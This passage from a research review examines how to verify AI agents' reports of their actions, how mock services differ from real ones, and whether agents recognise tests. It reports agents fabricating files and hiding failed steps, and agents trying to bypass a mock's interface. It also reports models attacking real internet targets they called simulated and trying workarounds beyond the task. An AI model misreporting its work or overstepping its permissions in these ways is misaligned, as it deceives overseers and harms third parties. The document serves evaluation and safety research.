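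*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns the ranking into a rule for grading agents that operate computers. It calls observations of the task's state "attested" and the agent's statements of intent or success "asserted". A screenshot taken after the action is attested, but a completion message or a screenshot taken before the action is only asserted. The grader can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but can never count a requirement as met on that evidence by itself. The surrounding software assigns the labels, so the agent cannot relabel its own evidence as attested.

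Judges can grade poorly even with a complete log. In Sanayei and colleagues' tests, two judges with the full log flagged sound runs more often than runs in which an attempted change had silently failed.

### Turning a report into claims and checks

The most detailed procedure for examining a finished run comes from Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*. It produces a certificate that lists the claims, the checks, the evidence and whatever remains unresolved. Six language-model roles do the work, but ordinary software computes the verdict, so no model can award a pass directly. The procedure has five steps:

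1. Extract the claims. Software makes an entry for each logged tool call, and a model breaks the agent's account into separate claims that can cite those entries. This happens before any check runs, so the results cannot influence the list of claims.
2. Turn the claims into checks. Another model decides what must be true for each claim to hold, and whether the log can settle the matter or only the state of the environment can. For the final outcome, this model sees the task but not the agent's account. The agent therefore cannot reduce its goal to "the provided tests pass". A critic then looks for cases in which every check would pass although the claim was false, or a check would fail although the claim was true.
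3. Run the checks. One model proposes a procedure for each check, such as running a test or reading a file, and another carries it out in a copy of the environment the agent left behind.
4. Review the evidence. A further model asks whether the procedure really answered the question, and can order another attempt.
5. List what stays unresolved. Each check ends as "holds", "refuted", "unavailable" or "failed". If every check that ran held but at least one was unavailable, the verdict is "partial". If all the evidence for the outcome comes from the log, the verdict is "unverified".

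Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks. For each of 89 tasks, the system had to pick a successful run out of five. In 53 tasks the five runs had all succeeded or all failed, so the choice mattered only in the other 36. The system picked a successful run in 30 of those, while a judge that used the same model to score the written record did so in 24. Across all 89 tasks, the totals were 80 and 74. The best published version of that judge, which used a different model, reached about 78. The scoring was generous, since a task counted if any of the runs tied for first place had succeeded.

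Running checks also exposed a fault that the benchmark's own tests had missed. One agent's fast program for a matrix calculation passed those tests, but Agent-as-a-Verifier tried 4,083 arrays and found an input for which the program's answer broke the condition stated in the task.

The six misses show the danger of relying on the agent's work. In two tasks, the system accepted a failed run because its checks used the agent's own output as the standard. The system made the same error in a task that asked for the fifth most similar document to a query. It compared the agent's answer with the agent's own recorded ranking, which was wrong, and so confirmed the mistake. A stronger model avoided this error but still accepted a failed database recovery after checking it against the database the agent had repaired.

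In two other tasks, the system read an instruction too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the remaining two, it could not run the decisive checks. The procedure is also slow, taking tens of minutes to certify a run that took about three minutes to produce.

### Which steps fail for a refund

The Terminal-Bench results depend on re-execution. Sun and colleagues had recordings instead of live environments, so they rebuilt each final state by running the agent's commands again in a fresh container. Repeating the commands is not safe for a run that issued a refund, so the grader would need a snapshot of the shop's own system from the end of the original run.

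The early steps still work with such a snapshot. The software can link "I refunded the 40 dollars" to the logged call to Stripe. A model can infer that the claim requires the money to reach the customer, and the critic can flag that a refund marked "succeeded" may fail later.

The procedure fails when it has to run the check. The obvious check is to look up the refund at Stripe or read the customer's bank statement, but the models that run and review checks on a captured environment have no network access. Sun and colleagues removed it so that checking a past run could not trigger a new action on a live service. The reviewer then has no result to review, the check ends as "unavailable", and the verdict is at best "partial". That verdict is correct, but the grader learns little about the refund beyond what was already in the log.

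A task with both local and outside effects could get a worse result. Suppose the agent must issue the refund and save a note about it in the shop's files. If the model that writes the checks accepts the log as proof of the refund, Stripe's first reply will pass that check. The saved note counts as evidence from the environment, so the rule against relying only on the log no longer applies. The whole outcome can then count as "verified" even though nobody has checked whether the customer received the money. Applying the rule separately to each outside effect would prevent this.

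### When the judge sees a shorter account

Long runs take a lot of reading, so a judge may receive a shortened account. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how this affects verdicts. Seven language models judged 2,203 cases from four benchmarks, using the full record and three reduced versions. One version merged several small steps into a single action. Another left out a helper agent's work and showed only what it returned. The third replaced the earlier part of the run with a marker.

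Among verdicts that were correct with the full record, 31.0 per cent became wrong or disappeared when steps were merged, 30.9 per cent when the helper's work was hidden, and 20.3 per cent when the early history was missing.

The judges failed in different ways depending on their instructions. When steps were merged, judges that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8 per cent of the cases they had previously judged correctly, and no verdict in 0.7 per cent. Judges that first had to cite sufficient evidence gave a wrong verdict in 10.6 per cent of such cases and no verdict in 24.0 per cent. They lost more of their correct verdicts, but their behaviour is better for checking claims about outside actions, because a judge without the evidence should decline to answer. The comparison is approximate, since the two groups did not start with the same set of correct verdicts.

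Restoring the missing details recovered 85.5 per cent of the lost verdicts. Some of the losses came from inconsistent judging rather than missing information. In a smaller experiment with two models, asking again with the same reduced record recovered 23 to 33 per cent. Restoring the names of the tools and actions recovered 34 to 54 per cent, and restoring everything recovered 74 to 83 per cent. For a refund, the names would show that the agent called the refund tool, but not the amount it requested or the reply it received.

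Sheshanarayana and Goli used fixed rules to remove details. An agent that summarises its own run can choose what to leave out, including the one error message that matters, so its summary could mislead a judge more often than removal by fixed rules would.

### Agents that gather their own proof

A judge needs to read less if the agent points it to the right evidence. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to complete tasks in Android apps and then prove that they had done so. At the end of a run, the agent submits a message and a list of step numbers. Software retrieves the tool call and response for each step, so the agent selects the evidence but cannot write it. The judge receives these records and must assume that anything not shown did not happen.

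The agent can also take extra actions to produce better evidence. When it clicks "Add extension" in a browser, the dialog box disappears, but this does little to prove that the extension was installed. Finding the extension's icon in the toolbar is much better proof. An agent could also look up a refund after issuing it, or open the sent folder after emailing a customer. A grader should limit these extra actions to reading, so that they do not change what is being checked.

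During training, the agent received 0.2 points for relevant evidence, even if it showed that the task had failed, and another 0.8 if the judge found the task complete. The judge examined the evidence three times and had to accept it at least twice. Qwen3-8B, a small model, completed 10.1 per cent of the 138 test tasks before training and 36.2 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning it on existing demonstrations of the same training tasks, without the search for evidence, raised its score only to 19.6 per cent. The trained agents submitted an average of about 1.5 pieces of evidence per run, so the judge had little to read.

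These results are promising for training, but they measure how often agents completed tasks, not how often an agent persuaded the judge that an unfinished task was complete.

An agent can also deceive the judge by leaving out a later step, such as one in which a refund's status changed to "failed", even if each pair of call and response it supplies is what Cai and colleagues call an "objective, unalterable fact". To prevent this, the software could add every later step that concerns the same refund, or let the judge open the rest of the log.

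### When agents make the evidence themselves

In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested what agents do when the evidence they need does not exist. They gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools, unhelpful files or impossible requests, and never asked the agents to deceive anyone. They define "upward deception" as a report that makes a task look successful when the trajectory shows that it failed, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

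| Obstacle | What the agent did | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file was broken | Did not report the failure | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file did not contain the answer | Did not report the problem | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the similar file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There was no download tool | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
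| There was no download tool | Made a local file and presented it as the download | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| The file did not exist online | Made a local file and presented it as the download | 45.0% | 0–70% |

In the worst cases, agents wrote whole documents, such as medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names, and then analysed them as if they had downloaded them. Guo and colleagues counted a run as honest if the report or the file contained any hint that the content was synthetic. GPT-5 often created such files too, but it usually labelled them, so its fabrication rates were only 5 and 0 per cent.

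The task would appear to have gone well to a judge that received only the saved file and the final summary. The log would show a command that wrote the file but no successful download. In some runs, the log also contained outputs such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer. This supports ranking logged outputs far above saved files as evidence.

Guo and colleagues reduced deception, but did not eliminate it, by telling three of the models not to guess and to report any problems. The models' deception rates fell from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent. Removing a required answer format, such as a choice between fixed options, also reduced unreported failures, from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent. If a grader asks agents to submit evidence on a form, the form should therefore let them report that the action failed.

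The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Every task contained an obstacle, so the rates do not measure how often agents fabricate evidence in ordinary work. GPT-5 was both a tested model and the judge, which is another reason to be cautious when comparing models.

### Asking for better evidence, or giving no verdict

Defenders of judging can answer that a grader can ask for evidence the agent cannot easily fabricate, rather than accept whatever it offers. The grader can require the original call and reply from the log instead of a pasted receipt. It can have the surrounding software capture a confirmation page and its web address instead of relying on a saved image. After the agent has finished, the grader can also choose a read-only check, such as looking up the refund, so that the agent cannot prepare only the evidence it expects to need.

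If that evidence doesn't exist, the grader can return "cannot be determined". Sauron instead marks unresolved criteria as unmet, which prevents unsupported passes but treats an unproven claim like a false one. VeriCUA distinguishes them by marking each requirement as met, unmet or unknown, and can decline to give a verdict on the run.

In tests on Android tasks, VeriCUA gave a verdict on 82 per cent of runs and was right on 95.1 per cent of those. An ordinary judge gave a verdict on every run and was right on 78.4 per cent. Declining the harder runs explains only part of the difference, because VeriCUA still matched the official result on 90.5 per cent of runs when Sun, Yu and colleagues counted every undecided run as a failure.

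VeriCUA could decide so many runs because it could inspect the Android device, including its files and databases, after the agent finished. For an effect outside the device, the grader would have to answer "cannot be determined" much more often. It can still judge each level of the claim separately instead of rejecting the whole report. For example, Stripe's logged reply can show that the refund was accepted, even if the grader cannot determine whether it was completed.

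## Does success against a mock carry over to the real service?

Li and colleagues, who built ClawEnvKit, defend mocks by arguing that a service's interface determines the skill an agent needs. Critics reply that real services differ from mocks in details nobody thought to copy. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of 22 incidents in a working agent system, gives an example from ordinary software. Developers tested the system in a Linux container that was more permissive than the Macs it ran on, so some faults appeared only on the Macs. They tested one fix only in the container and shipped it broken twice in one day.

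The dispute involves both fidelity and transfer. Fidelity is how closely a mock's replies match those of the real service. Transfer is how well an agent trained or graded on the mock performs on the real service, and how accurately it reports its actions there. High fidelity doesn't guarantee transfer, because a mock may copy every reply and still be used only for easy tasks. An agent may also learn a useful skill from a crude mock.

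### Comparing mocks with recorded replies

*MIRAGE* (2026), a study of simulated services for software testing, measures fidelity at two levels. The lower level requires the simulator's replies to have the right status codes and structure. The higher level also requires the values that the caller reads, such as an error message or a converted amount, to be right. If a shop requests a 40-dollar refund and a mock returns a correctly formatted receipt for 400 dollars, the mock passes only at the lower level.

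In *ClawsBench*, Li, Choe and colleagues (2026) compared mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Docs, Drive and Slack with the real services. They recorded 169 requests and replies from real accounts, then checked the fields in the mocks' replies and the changes each request made. They also wrote 328 automated tests of the replies' structure.

The comparison revealed 11 recurring classes of bug, which they fixed before testing any agents, and 65 surprising behaviours of the real services. They did not study how the bugs would affect agents' reports, but some of the likely effects are easy to see:

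| Bug in the mock | Behaviour of the real service | Likely effect on reports |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the whole record after a change | Returns only a few fields | The agent learns to confirm details from the reply, and may guess them when the real reply omits them |
| Applies the wrong rule when a request changes the state | Applies its own rule | The agent describes a result that the real service would not produce |
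| Returns a fixed value for a field | Calculates the value each time | The agent reports an outdated number |
| Lacks items that every real account has | Always includes them | The agent reports that an item does not exist |

The bug in the first row was the most common. It matters for a refund because an agent used to getting the amount in the reply may not look it up.

Even after these fixes, the Slack mock covers only 45 of the real service's 83 operations. The recordings date from March 2026, so the mocks will become outdated as the services change. The comparison covers only replies and stored records, so it doesn't show whether a message would reach a customer.

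A mock's error messages need particular care, because an agent that receives a vague error cannot say what went wrong. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulations of 14 tools from Lark, an office application, with 50 recorded exchanges, half of which had failed. A baseline simulator returned generic errors where Lark returned specific codes. A simulator written in code scored roughly three times as high as the baseline on two measures of text similarity to the real replies.

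A mock may also offer shortcuts that the real service lacks. In 7,224 test runs by Li, Choe and colleagues, some agents tried to open the mock calendar's database directly. File permissions stopped every attempt, and the agents went back to using the service normally. On a less protected mock, an agent could have read or changed records in a way that Google would not allow.

### When a fault looks like an ordinary reply

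Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, describes a sandbox that returned wrong results without any error. The agent worked for a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong and had to email quarterly results to eligible clients, chosen from 415 invented contacts. Voroshilov measured whom the agent searched for and contacted, not whether its reports were true. But each of the four faults found during the pilot could also mislead a grader that compares reports with the actual records:

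| Fault | Possible report | Problem for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| An unrecognised query returned no results instead of an error | "No clients match" | The report is false, although the agent honestly repeated the reply |
| The search ignored misspelled field names and returned every contact | "I emailed only clients who agreed to marketing" | The report is false, although the agent believed it had filtered the list |
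| Every portfolio had the same figures | "Your portfolio gained this much", after the agent looked up the wrong client | The report matches the records, although the agent made a mistake |
| A broader search returned only the 50 most suitable contacts | "I contacted only eligible clients", after the agent tried to reach others | The report is true only because of the fault |

The fault in the last row hid the behaviour the study was meant to measure, but it caused no test to fail. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent. Because of the various faults, Voroshilov had to throw out 51 pilot runs. A script with 15 checks now tests the corrections before each run.

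The analysis had errors too. At first, it counted emails as sent when a safeguard had blocked them, which reversed the result of one experiment. Graders, like agents, can therefore confuse attempted actions with completed ones.

Real services can also fail silently. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) cites a bug report about a tool server for NetBox, a program for managing networks. A misleading description of a filter led the server to return all records without warning. A mock that returned a clear error instead would be less realistic. Copying such faults is reasonable as long as the grader knows about them.

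Graders can handle a mock's faulty replies by scoring honesty and accuracy separately. They can judge honesty by comparing the agent's report with the replies it received, and accuracy by comparing the report with the final records. If an agent faithfully repeats a wrong reply, the two scores will differ, and a person can then check whether the mock is at fault.

### A mailbox that does not change

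In *EmailBench*, Singh, Uniyal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 206 office tasks, most of them built around an invented mailbox of 65 messages. The mock logs the agent's actions but leaves the original messages unchanged. If an agent moves a message out of the inbox and then lists the messages again, neither the list nor the folder counts will have changed.

This design can penalise careful agents. Suppose an agent moves a message, checks the inbox, finds the message still there and reports that the move failed. The report is honest but conflicts with the grader's log, whereas an agent that claimed success without checking would pass.

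In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to sort messages into three new folders. It created the folders and moved some messages, but then listed messages again, created the same three folders a second time, and kept reading the inbox until it ran out of steps. All six automatic checks passed, but a language-model judge failed the run because the agent had not finished. Singh and colleagues say the run cannot show how much of the failure came from the agent's planning and how much from the mock.

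The mock's records are also inconsistent. The inbox count is 42, but the folder contains 50 messages, so two honest agents could report different totals. The calendar drops fractions of an hour, which leaves four events with no duration. An agent might correctly report what the calendar shows and still not match the expected answer.

Such faults can do more damage in training than in testing. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which audited training environments, warns that zero scores caused by environment faults correlate with the agent's behaviour, so they bias learning instead of only adding noise. Training with a mailbox that never changes could teach agents to stop checking their work, although checking usually makes their reports more accurate.

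It is unclear how common these problems are. *ProbeAgent* (2026) classified 940 failed runs and attributed only 3.1 per cent to the test software. However, in a random sample of 20 of its environments, six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) found cases on two leaderboards in which the grader had not run or the agent had never taken a recorded action. These cases looked like ordinary results, so a low rate of visible errors is weak evidence that a mock works properly.

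### Adding mock apps to real ones

Tang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more directly in *Training Open Models for Agentic Phone Use*. They first trained a small model on recorded examples from real and mock phone apps. They then trained two versions of it for 50 steps each with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. One version trained only on real apps, and the other split its attempts equally between real apps and mocks reconstructed from recordings of real use.

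People then judged whether each version had completed 150 tasks on real phones. Tang and colleagues also tested the models on AndroidWorld, a separate benchmark of Android tasks:

| Tasks completed | Before reinforcement learning | Real apps only | Real and mock apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single app | 34% | 54% | 62% |
| Small apps inside WeChat | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Several apps | 22% | 20% | 18% |
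| All 150 real-phone tasks | 36.7% | 40.7% | 45.3% |
| AndroidWorld | 60.3% | 77.2% | 83.2% |

Mocks seem to be a useful addition to real apps in training, but the evidence is modest. On real phones, the version that also used mocks completed only seven more of the 150 tasks than the version trained on real apps alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also did better on AndroidWorld. No version had reinforcement learning on mocks alone, so the experiment can't show whether mocks could replace real apps, though Tang and colleagues argue that they should not.

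Better grading, rather than realistic mocks, may also explain the gain. Programs could check the mock apps' stored state. Results in the real apps often depended on records on a company's server, so a language model had to judge those attempts from what appeared on the screen. The version that used mocks therefore received more reliable rewards for half of its attempts.

Performance did not improve on tasks that involved several apps. Tang and colleagues suggest that this was partly because most of their mock tasks used only one app. Similarly, practising refunds and emails separately may not be enough to prepare an agent to copy a refund number from a payment service into an email.

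### A simulator that explains its errors

A less faithful environment can be better for training. Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, used a language model to invent the replies of office tools and to decide whether the agent had succeeded. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in this simulated environment on tasks with one application and tested it on tasks with two or three. They trained another copy in the benchmark's original environment.

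| Training | Two-application tasks | Three-application tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Examples, then the original environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Examples, then the simulated environment | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li, Inan and colleagues attribute the advantage to more helpful error messages. In one case, the original environment returned a fixed failure message, while the simulator reported that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. The agent then adjusted its plan and completed the task.

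The original environment, which the paper calls "real", is OfficeBench, a benchmark sandbox rather than a live office service. The experiment therefore compares two artificial environments and gives no direct evidence that success against a mock carries over to real services.

The extra help could also make it harder to train agents to report accurately. If a bank declines a refund without giving a reason, the agent should say it does not know why. An agent that has always received explanations gets little practice at this and may invent a reason. Li, Inan and colleagues measured only whether agents completed their tasks, so their results do not show whether this happens.

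### Practising on real replies

*Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its simulator on recordings of real services. A language model first explored 993 tools on 240 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. The researchers then wrote tasks whose answers appeared in the recorded replies. In one task, the agent must find out whether amazon.com or netflix.com was registered first, and by how many years.

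During training, the simulator returns a recorded reply if the agent's request matches an earlier one. If the request differs slightly, a language model writes a reply based on similar recordings. If it differs substantially, the simulator returns an error. In tests with 124,765 tool calls, the simulator rejected 34.7 per cent in this way. Of the replies to the remaining calls, 78.9 per cent were exact copies of real ones, so only about half of all calls received a real reply. Some of the rejected calls might have worked on the real service.

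Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new Firefly tasks from 28.1 to 41.5 per cent. The model also improved on other benchmarks, so it is less likely to have only memorised the recordings. Its score on the retail tasks in τ²-Bench rose from 49.1 to 62.7 per cent. On MCPMark, which runs real MCP servers, its score rose from 40 to 60 per cent for file tasks and from 9.5 to 13.3 per cent for standard database tasks.

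This is good evidence that practice with recorded replies can improve an agent's use of working tools. It is weaker evidence for refunds and emails, because Lu and colleagues excluded every service that required a login or remembered earlier calls. Their training could help an agent look up a refund, but not learn when it is safe to resend a refund request. They also didn't measure how much of the gain came from using real replies instead of invented ones.

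*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) tested whether a sandbox produces the same failures as a real service. The researchers replaced one sandbox tool, a distance calculator, with recorded replies from a commercial driving-distance service and retrained their models. The retrained models showed the same weaknesses. They became less accurate when the tool returned an empty reply, and they seldom refused to continue after a fatal error. Models trained only on examples almost never refused.

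This supports the defenders of mocks, since an agent that ignores a fatal error in a sandbox may well ignore one from a real service. But the experiment covers only one lookup tool that changes nothing, and a wrong distance is easier to correct than a duplicate refund.

### Completing tasks and reporting them truthfully

Most of this evidence is about task success. An agent can get better at issuing refunds without becoming more honest about the ones that fail, so graders have to measure separately whether its reports are true.

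| Study | What it scores | Does it check the agent's report? |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Whether people judge the phone task complete | No |
| Li, Inan and colleagues | Whether the agent completes the office task | Not separately |
| Lu and colleagues | Whether the final answer matches recorded information | Yes, for facts the agent looked up, but not for actions |
| *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* | Accuracy, and whether the agent refuses after a fatal error | Partly |
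| Li, Choe and colleagues | Final records and harmful actions | No |
| Singh and colleagues | Final records, the answer and the judge's opinion | Partly, but only on a mock |

None of these studies compares how often an agent makes false claims about its actions on a mock with how often the same agent does so on the real service. Whether honest reporting carries over is therefore untested, even if the case that other skills carry over is fairly good.

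To test this directly, a grader could give the same agent the same refund and email tasks on a mock and on real services with accounts the grader controls. Both versions should include failures, such as a declined refund and a bounced email. The grader would then compare each of the agent's reports with the records and calculate the rate of false claims for each version.

The test would need many runs if false claims are rare. Suppose the agent makes a false claim in 2 per cent of mock runs and 4 per cent of real runs. Researchers would need about 1,140 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. At 1.46 dollars per payment, the real runs would cost about 1,700 dollars in processing fees, and the payment company would have to allow the test. If the rates did differ, the researchers would still have to find out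 whether the cause was a detail missing from the mock or the agent's suspicion that the service was not real.

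## Do agents recognise mock services, and does it change what they do and report?

A grader has to ask separately whether an agent can tell that a service is a mock, whether it says so, and whether its actions or its honesty change. Suppose an agent has to issue a refund in a mock shop, and the order is from "Test Customer" and dated 1 January 1970. The agent may infer that the customer does not exist, and may or may not mention this. Either way, it may treat the refund as it would a real one, or become more or less careful about what it does and reports.

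Researchers usually check whether a model can tell a test from real use by showing it a record and asking which one it came from. They search its reasoning, the text it writes before it acts, for unprompted statements that it is being tested. They have to vary the clues that suggest a test, and keep everything else the same, to find out whether recognition changes what the model does or reports.

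Mock recognition also differs from evaluation awareness, the agent's inference that someone is testing it. An agent can suspect a test while using a real payment service, or think a service is fake without suspecting that anyone is grading it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* because they could distort results in opposite directions. An agent may misbehave more than it would in real use if it thinks nothing is real, and less if it thinks someone is checking its conduct.

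### Clues in the environment and in the task

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Some clues are in the environment, such as an implausible tool reply, and others are in the task itself. A badly formatted receipt would be an environment clue, while an instruction to refund a customer in secret would be a task clue, because it would look like a test of conduct even on a perfect copy of Stripe.

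To separate the two, they collected records of their colleagues using Claude Code, a coding agent, and had models attempt the same tasks in a simulation. The simulation used Petri, a tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the tool replies for another. They showed models a real record and a simulated one and asked which was the test. On these ordinary tasks, most models did no better than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62 per cent of the time. Models recognised tests much more easily when the tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, often explaining that the situation was unusually sensitive.

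This is encouraging for tests of routine refunds, although it covers only coding work and models from 2025. Clues in the task may also be less of a problem than they seem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues point out that if real users set the same suspicious-looking tasks, the agent will suspect a test in real use too, so the test is still representative. That holds for tasks sampled from a shop's actual requests, but not for a set of tests in which something always goes wrong.

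Environment clues are easier to list and fix. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat. In early runs some agents worked out that they were in a simulation, and their reports showed how. Most of the clues could have a counterpart in a mock shop:

| Clue in the habitat | Correction | Possible counterpart in a mock shop |
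|---|---|---|
| Equipment readings were zero at the start | Run the habitat for 24 simulated hours before the agent takes over | An established shop with no past orders |
| Timestamps counted up from zero | Use calendar dates | Orders dated 1970 |
| The crew had placeholder names | Use the names of living astronauts | "Test Customer" |
| Two readings in a row had the same time | Move the clock forward with each tool call | A refund and a later lookup with the same time |
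| Sensor names matched a known simulator | Use realistic equipment names | Card numbers from Stripe's public test list |
| The agent could read the simulation's files | Restrict the agent to its own workspace | A control interface that the agent can open |

Habdank also fixed outright faults. Crew members had sometimes vanished briefly from their compartments, and some displayed units did not match the controls. Such faults can spoil the results even if the agent never notices them.

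When a grader injects a fault to test whether an agent reports honestly, the fault itself can reveal the test. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) recreated the conditions of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents left their test environment. In one task, an agent had to fill in missing blood-test results from files on Google Drive. The task was impossible because the agent had no internet access, and the proxy, a server that fetches outside files for the agent, could not fetch these ones.

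Across the rebuilt tasks, agents often suspected that they were being tested or that the task was artificial. They most often guessed that the test was whether they would fabricate an answer, and next most often that it was a test of capability or creative problem-solving. In one run, the model GLM 5.2 noted that the proxy was broken and reasoned that the benchmark might be a check on whether it would use the proxy correctly, give up or "fabricate data". It then decided that the benchmark was testing capability or creative problem-solving, which encouraged it to try workarounds outside the scope of its task.

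GLM 5.2 also expressed concern about fabricating data in 47 of 64 runs of the blood-test task. An honest agent would have the same concern in a real hospital, so the concern does not by itself show that GLM 5.2 suspected a test. Slocum and colleagues did not measure whether suspecting a test changed how honestly agents reported.

A declined refund or a missing reply could also make an agent suspect that the service is a mock. The best remedy is to make such faults about as frequent as they are in the real service, so that everything works in most tasks. Testing then takes more runs. If one refund in 50 fails, the grader needs about 50 runs to observe each failure.

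### What models say about the services they use

Habdank's corrections seemed to work. In 672 runs, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three of the agents' reports, and in none of these did the agent claim to be in a simulation. The reasoning of some models was quite different. Even before the experiment introduced any misleading messages, related words appeared in the reasoning in these shares of runs:

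| Model | Runs with recorded reasoning | Runs that mentioned a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 140 | 8% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69 | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 | 72 | 75% |

A reader of the reports alone would have concluded that the agents no longer noticed the simulation. Counting words is a crude method, because an agent may use "simulate" when it reasons about how equipment behaves, or recognise a simulation without writing the word. Habdank had no recorded reasoning from GPT-5.6 or the Claude models, so it is unknown how often they recognised the simulation.

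In its study of Claude Mythos 5, the Institute covered more models and had access to their full reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight recent models simulated cybersecurity exercises based on 100 scenarios. They distinguished between a model considering whether a service is simulated and a model stating, as a working assumption, that it is. Most models considered the possibility in more than half of their runs. All except GPT-6 Astra said that services were real more often than they said that services were simulated, and many runs contained both statements.

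Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether models said that their tool results were fabricated, meaning invented rather than produced by running the command. GPT-6 Astra said so in 89 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 24 per cent, and each of the others in less than 10 per cent. These statements were correct, because another language model was inventing every result. However, cybersecurity exercises often include simulated parts even when the tools are real, so an agent has more reason to raise the question there than when it issues a refund.

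GPT-6 Astra's rate was 3 per cent in the habitat and 89 per cent in the cybersecurity exercises, so the rate depends heavily on the test. The habitat ran on a physical simulator with consistent state, whereas a language model invented the replies in the exercises. The tasks and counting methods also differed, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most.

Asking a model what an exercise was for gives a higher estimate of how often it recognises a test than counting unprompted mentions. Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test of its alignment, meaning whether it keeps to intended goals and limits, in 2 per cent of runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test in 45 per cent of its answers. Some of the difference may arise because the question makes the model think about something it had not considered.

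Agents can also make correct statements for bad reasons. An earlier study of GPT-6 Astra, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another. It correctly spotted a programming error in a simulated CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. But it also miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as 63 characters and argued that the fingerprint was therefore fake.

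These statements are also difficult to measure. The Institute's tools sometimes missed Astra's remarks about simulation when they scanned whole transcripts, because its style of reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models. The researchers had to assess each message and block of reasoning separately. A low rate of mock recognition may therefore mean that the scanner missed remarks written in a new model's style.

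### When models called the real internet a simulation

Agents can also mistake a real service for a mock. In the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models that were supposed to be offline reached the real internet. In July, the company had said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September it withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

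During one run, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. At one point it reached a real Stripe checkout page, called it simulated and entered a well-known test card number. To find out whether the model could have recognised its mistake, Anthropic showed each tool output from the run to a fresh copy of the model, without the earlier context. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model had interpreted about 1 per cent that way, treated 72 per cent as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the rest.

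Some of this gap might be reasonable, because the model in the run had been told it was offline and the fresh copies had not. Anthropic therefore also changed the evidence and replayed the run from two points. At one of them, the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. Realistic evidence there raised the share of replays in which the model said its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in about 45 per cent of replays either way.

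Only an unambiguous statement stopped the model from continuing by the original route. When Anthropic added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and was not an emulation or a replica, the model never took that route, but in 22 per cent of these replays it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

The model's answers also depended on how Anthropic asked. It admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of ordinary answers, but in 27 per cent when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. In one exchange, it estimated a 5 per cent chance that its target was real. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 2 per cent or less without any new evidence.

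Two other models in the incidents behaved differently:

| Model | What it said about its surroundings | What changed its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were simulated | An unambiguous statement that the target was real, but not weaker evidence |
| An internal research model | It was in a complete replica of the internet | Recognising a real company, though only in some replays |
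| Claude Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company taking part in the exercise | Notice that it lacked permission, but not further evidence that the target was real |

The internal model stopped in the original run after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within 10 steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always stopped when Anthropic added a statement to its reasoning that the company was real. Its belief about the company therefore seems to have affected whether it stopped, whereas most of what Mythos 5 said did not seem to affect what it did.

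Opus 4.7 responded more to a notice prohibiting access than to evidence that the company was real. It interacted with the company's website in about 69 per cent of replays, and in about 67 per cent when Anthropic added evidence that the business had existed for years. The rate fell to about 23 per cent when the site displayed a banner prohibiting access.

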